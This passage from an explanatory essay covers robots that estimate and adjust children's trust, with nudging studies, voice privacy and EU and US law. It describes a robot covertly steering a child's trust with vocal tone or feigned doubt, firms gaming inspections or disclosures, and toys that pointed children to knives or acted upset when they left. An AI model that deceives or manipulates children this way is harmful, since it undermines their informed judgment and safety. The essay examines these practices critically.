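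The detector could be useful for this even if it is too inaccurate to protect any one child. Suppose it is right 55% of the time, like the best Trust-UBA result for a single question, and a company tests two versions of a robot. Children trust the first version highly in 40% of conversations and the second in 50%. The detector would report high trust in 49% of conversations with the first version and 50% with the second. With 100,000 conversations for each version, that one-point difference is about 4.5 times its standard error, so the company could be confident that children trust the second version more.

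Robot makers could use the same method to reduce overtrust. They could test different ways for a robot to express doubt with child volunteers whose parents have agreed, then sell the version that reduces overtrust more, with no trust detector included.

Velner and colleagues want someone to monitor whether robots use trust calibration responsibly. An inspector could check whether each intervention narrows the gap between the child's trust and the robot's reliability. If a child is 90% sure of a claim that has a 60% chance of being true, a robot that raises the child's confidence to 95% widens the gap from 30 points to 35 and fails the check. But a dishonest company could set the claim's reliability at 95% in its software, and the same intervention would pass. So the inspector would have to measure the robot's accuracy independently.

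### Children who took a machine's suggestions

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably affects what people choose, while leaving every option open and easy to take. In *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots*, Ali Mehenni and colleagues (2021) tested spoken nudges on 91 French-speaking children aged 5 to 10 at a private primary school. The children talked to a Pepper robot, an adapted Google Home speaker or a person during a game about social preferences, such as willingness to share. In the first results, the robot and the speaker influenced the children's decisions more than the person did.

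If about 30 children met each partner, a difference between two partners had to be at least about three quarters of a standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference that large would matter in a shop, but small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The children's decisions also don't show whether they trusted the machines, since some may have gone along with a novel partner for fun.

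Ali Mehenni and colleagues also labelled the children's emotions, understanding and interest in the recordings, and tested whether a program could detect such states from how the children sounded. They wanted to build a nudging system that adapts to its user. That system would have the same structure as the Twente loop but a different goal.

Later experiments with adults don't clearly confirm that machines are more persuasive than people. In *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions*, Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues (2022) asked 49 people in Paris how willing they were to adopt habits such as buying an electric car. A robot, a smart speaker or a woman then presented an advantage or disadvantage of each habit and asked again. The early results suggested that machines could influence people as much as a human could, but each of the six groups had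 only about eight people.

In *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans*, Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers (2024) asked 98 people about seven habits. They concluded that people changed their opinions on more questions with a human than with a machine. Opinions changed by a statistically significant amount on four questions with the human, two with the robot and one with the smart speaker, which had another result at the threshold for significance.

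That count is fragile because about one of the 21 comparisons would look significant by chance. After the strict Bonferroni correction, one significant result remains for the robot, one for the speaker and none for the human. The experiment is weak evidence that people are more persuasive than machines, and it offers little evidence about children, who had played a game instead of discussing green beans and electric cars.

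### What a child's voice reveals

Velner and colleagues warn that a voice can reveal a person's identity, personality and emotions. It may also give clues about health, since a cold or a speech disorder changes how a child sounds. The researchers propose asking for consent before the conversation, using the voice only to benefit that conversation, and storing recordings only when necessary, with encryption and limited access.

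A parent can consent for their own child, but not for a friend who joins in. A parent's consent also doesn't ensure that the child understands what the robot is doing. Two children in the Twente interviews disliked devices that listen in, and a child like that might want to know that a robot is also judging how they sound. But a child who knows this may speak differently, which would make the robot's estimate of their trust less reliable.

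Limited storage seems to conflict with the detector's need for a baseline, because the Trust-UBA program worked better when researchers adjusted for each speaker's usual voice. But the robot can keep a baseline without keeping recordings. After the *n*th utterance, it can update its average for a feature such as pitch with the formula

new average = old average + (latest value − old average) / *n*

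and then delete the sound. Storing an average and a measure of spread for 16 features takes 32 numbers, or about 128 bytes. Five seconds of ordinary speech audio takes about 160,000 bytes. The 32 numbers still describe the child's voice, and could help someone tell one sibling from another, but nobody can play them back to hear what the child said.

Recordings used to train the detector are harder to delete, because researchers need many of them, from children of different ages and languages, and must keep them long enough to check doubtful labels. Researchers can limit the intrusion by recording volunteers in a separate study instead of families who buy the robot.

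Processing on the device would keep the detector's measurements inside the robot, but this protects little if the robot still sends the child's speech over the internet to a language model, as many toys do. Local processing also makes misuse harder to monitor, because an inspector can't review a conversation that left no record. As a compromise, the robot could save its estimates and interventions but not the audio.

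### Influencing a child without saying so

A robot could lower a child's trust by speaking in a flatter voice whenever the child seems too trusting, and the child might never notice. In *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, Calboli (2022) discusses when such hidden influence is acceptable. Citing work on public policy, Calboli argues that people in a democracy should be able to detect an attempt to influence them, recognise its aim and resist it. A child who hears only a flat voice may not be able to do any of these.

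Calboli follows a narrower definition of nudging that excludes giving people relevant information. By this standard, a robot that says "I'm not sure about Sydney" is not nudging the child if its confidence in the answer is low. The same statement is deceptive if the robot's confidence is 95% and it expresses doubt because it has rated the child as too trusting in general. Inviting the child to check an atlas is a more open nudge, because it prompts the child to think and the child can easily see its purpose.

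Some ways of changing trust also have side effects. Velner and colleagues mention that designers give voice assistants female voices because people find them more trustworthy, but a female-voiced assistant that always says yes can reinforce an image of women as submissive. A robot that switched to a voice children trusted less would teach them to judge information by the speaker's sex, which has no bearing on whether the information is right.

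Teachers also use hidden influence, which could be offered as a defence of robots that do so. A teacher may make a deliberate mistake to check whether the class is paying attention, and announcing it first would defeat the purpose. But the teacher usually reveals the mistake afterwards, and parents know whom to complain to. A robot that did the same would have to tell the child at the end of the conversation, when the child may already have left.

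An intervention may still work when the child knows about it. In the experiments by van Straten and colleagues, children's trust fell when an adult or the robot explained what the robot lacked. A robot could tell a child at the first meeting that it listens for signs of trust and will point out doubtful answers. It would not have to announce each estimate of the child's trust, and doing so could make the child feel understood and raise trust again.

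Disclosure can also become a formality. Calboli notes that a robot can vary how openly it explains itself to each user and monitor which combinations of nudge and explanation still change behaviour. A company could use this to choose the explanation children are most likely to ignore, while truthfully claiming that every child received one.

### Better answers, or no answer

A more accurate robot leaves less room for overtrust. A child's confidence can't exceed 100%, so average overtrust can be at most 20 points for a robot that is right 80% of the time, and at most five points for one that is right 95% of the time. Limiting overtrust this way doesn't require persuading the child, or recording the child's voice for anything except understanding the question.

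This limit also means that a trust estimate could rarely affect what the robot does. The robot intervenes only when *t* − *r* > *m*, where *t* is the child's confidence in the answer, *r* is the answer's reliability and *m* is the margin. Because *t* is at most 1, the robot can never intervene when *r* is at least 1 − *m*. With a 20-point margin, it never intervenes on an answer that has at least an 80% chance of being right, however much the child trusts that answer.

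The robot could decline to give its less reliable answers, but the child would then lose any that were right. If the robot gives them with a spoken warning instead, children who are willing to check them can still use them. Estimating children's trust could help the robot decide which children need the warning, although false alarms would make it warn some who don't.

Reading and steering a child's trust doesn't help when the robot is confidently wrong, so makers have good reason to first improve the robot's accuracy and its estimates of its own reliability. These improvements help every child without giving sellers a new way to identify trusting children.

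### Whether trust counts as an emotion in European law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A robot that estimates trust from a pupil's voice may fall under the ban, depending on whether trust counts as an emotion.

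On the narrower reading of the EU AI Act, trust is not an emotion. Lee and See define it as an attitude, and the Act's introductory text lists examples of emotions such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and excitement, but not trust. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also covers intentions, but Article 5 refers only to inferring emotions.

On the wider reading, the Act's list of emotions gives only examples, and trust based on feeling is similar enough to count. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts, favour a broad understanding of emotion and treat inferring students' interest and attention as prohibited. A detector that uses signs of nervousness or excitement in a child's voice to estimate trust would fit this reading even better. The Act's reasons for the ban, including poor reliability and differences between people, also apply to trust detectors.

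Whether the ban applies also depends on the kind of cue the robot reads. The Act's definition of biometric data covers physical and behavioural characteristics, which can include the sound of a voice, but the guidelines place the analysis of written text, such as a transcript, outside the ban. A robot that looked only for questions such as "Are you sure?" would therefore probably be allowed, while one that measured pitch would not. Response delay is less certain, because the guidelines treat the way a person types as biometric, and the timing of speech is similar.

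| What the robot uses | In a school | In a museum or at home |
|---|---|---|
| Only the child's words | Probably outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| The sound of the voice, if trust is not an emotion | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| The sound of the voice, if trust is an emotion | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk system |

A homework robot could hardly use the safety exception, since wrong homework answers don't put anyone in danger. A museum is probably not an education institution, but a lesson there for a visiting class is harder to classify. The Act also imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as documentation and human oversight, which it phases in later than its bans. An organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, so on the wider reading a museum couldn't secretly estimate children's trust from their voices. The Act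 exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, which may cover some experiments but not a later product.

### Taking advantage of a child's age

Article 5 also bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, if it materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that encourages children to take increasingly dangerous challenges in exchange for digital rewards. A robot that raised a child's trust to get the child to climb onto a high shelf would clearly risk breaking this rule.

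The AI Act applies less clearly to selling. If a robot persuades a child to want one cheap accessory, a court could find the harm too small. But under the Act's introductory text, harm can be financial and can build up over time, so a robot that prompted many small purchases might cross the threshold. An older EU directive on unfair commercial practices bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy a product or to persuade their parents to buy it. That ban doesn't require proof of significant harm, so it could cover a robot saying "ask your mum to buy me a hat" even if the AI Act doesn't.

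Hidden attempts to lower trust probably fall outside Article 5 in most cases, because doubting a correct answer about Australia rarely causes significant harm. Article 5 could apply if a robot undermined a child's trust in correct safety advice.

### Children's data in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to a recording of an identifiable child, whether or not trust counts as an emotion. If an online service offered directly to children relies on consent to process their data, a parent must give that consent for children under 16, although countries may lower the age to 13. The robot's maker may collect only the data it needs for its purpose and can't freely reuse recordings for an unrelated purpose, such as advertising.

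Biometric data receive extra protection if the maker uses them to identify someone. A trust score alone probably doesn't qualify. But a robot in a home with two siblings has to use the right child's baseline, and recognising the children by voice would bring it under the stricter rules. The maker could avoid this by having the robot ask each child to press a button with their name on it.

Health information also has extra protection. On a narrow reading, a recording counts as health data only if the maker uses it to learn about health. A 2022 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice supports a wider reading, because it extended the protection to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. If courts applied this broadly to voices, the maker might need explicit consent even for a robot that never checked for signs of illness.

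The US Federal Trade Commission amended its children's privacy rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule generally requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It already covered recordings of a child's voice, and the amended version adds voiceprints and other biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise someone.

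The Commission had proposed adding all data derived from a voice to the definition, but left this out of the final rule. A trust score that nobody can link to a child may therefore fall outside the definition. But if the company stores the score with the child's name or account, the score becomes personal information about that child.

The amended rule also lets a company collect a child's voice recording without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to respond to the child's request, doesn't share it and deletes it immediately afterwards. Estimating the child's trust seems to be a separate purpose that requires consent, because the child asked only about Australia. This is especially so if the robot keeps a baseline for the next conversation. A maker could argue, however, that estimating trust is part of responding well.

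### New laws on toys and companions

New York has gone further by banning AI chatbot toys for five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the ban on 24 November 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… toy story*, after tests found toys that told children where to find matches and knives. Faisal (2026) reports in *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* that some toys also acted upset when a child had to leave, and calls New York the second US state with such a ban. The law takes effect 90 days after the signing, around 22 February 2027. Companies that break it face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Cluley, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*).

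The ban covers toys with embedded or integrated chatbots. TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) gives examples that include robots that converse with children over the internet. A toy robot that sensed and corrected overtrust would be banned along with one that encouraged it. A museum's search robot is probably not a toy, but a homework robot sold for children's bedrooms might be. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a toy that runs its chatbot entirely on the device. The word "embedded" suggests it does, but the references to the internet suggest it might not.

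California instead regulates companion chatbots, under a law that has applied since January 2026. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the user is talking to AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it may cover a robot that remembers the child and asks about their day, but not one that only looks up facts. The required notices would tell the child that the robot is a machine, but not which of its answers to doubt.

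The EU also adopted a new toy safety regulation in 2025, which requires makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health. It doesn't apply until August 2030. Until then, a talking toy sold in Europe must follow the older toy rules and the laws on AI, data and advertising, none of which limits how much a child may trust it.
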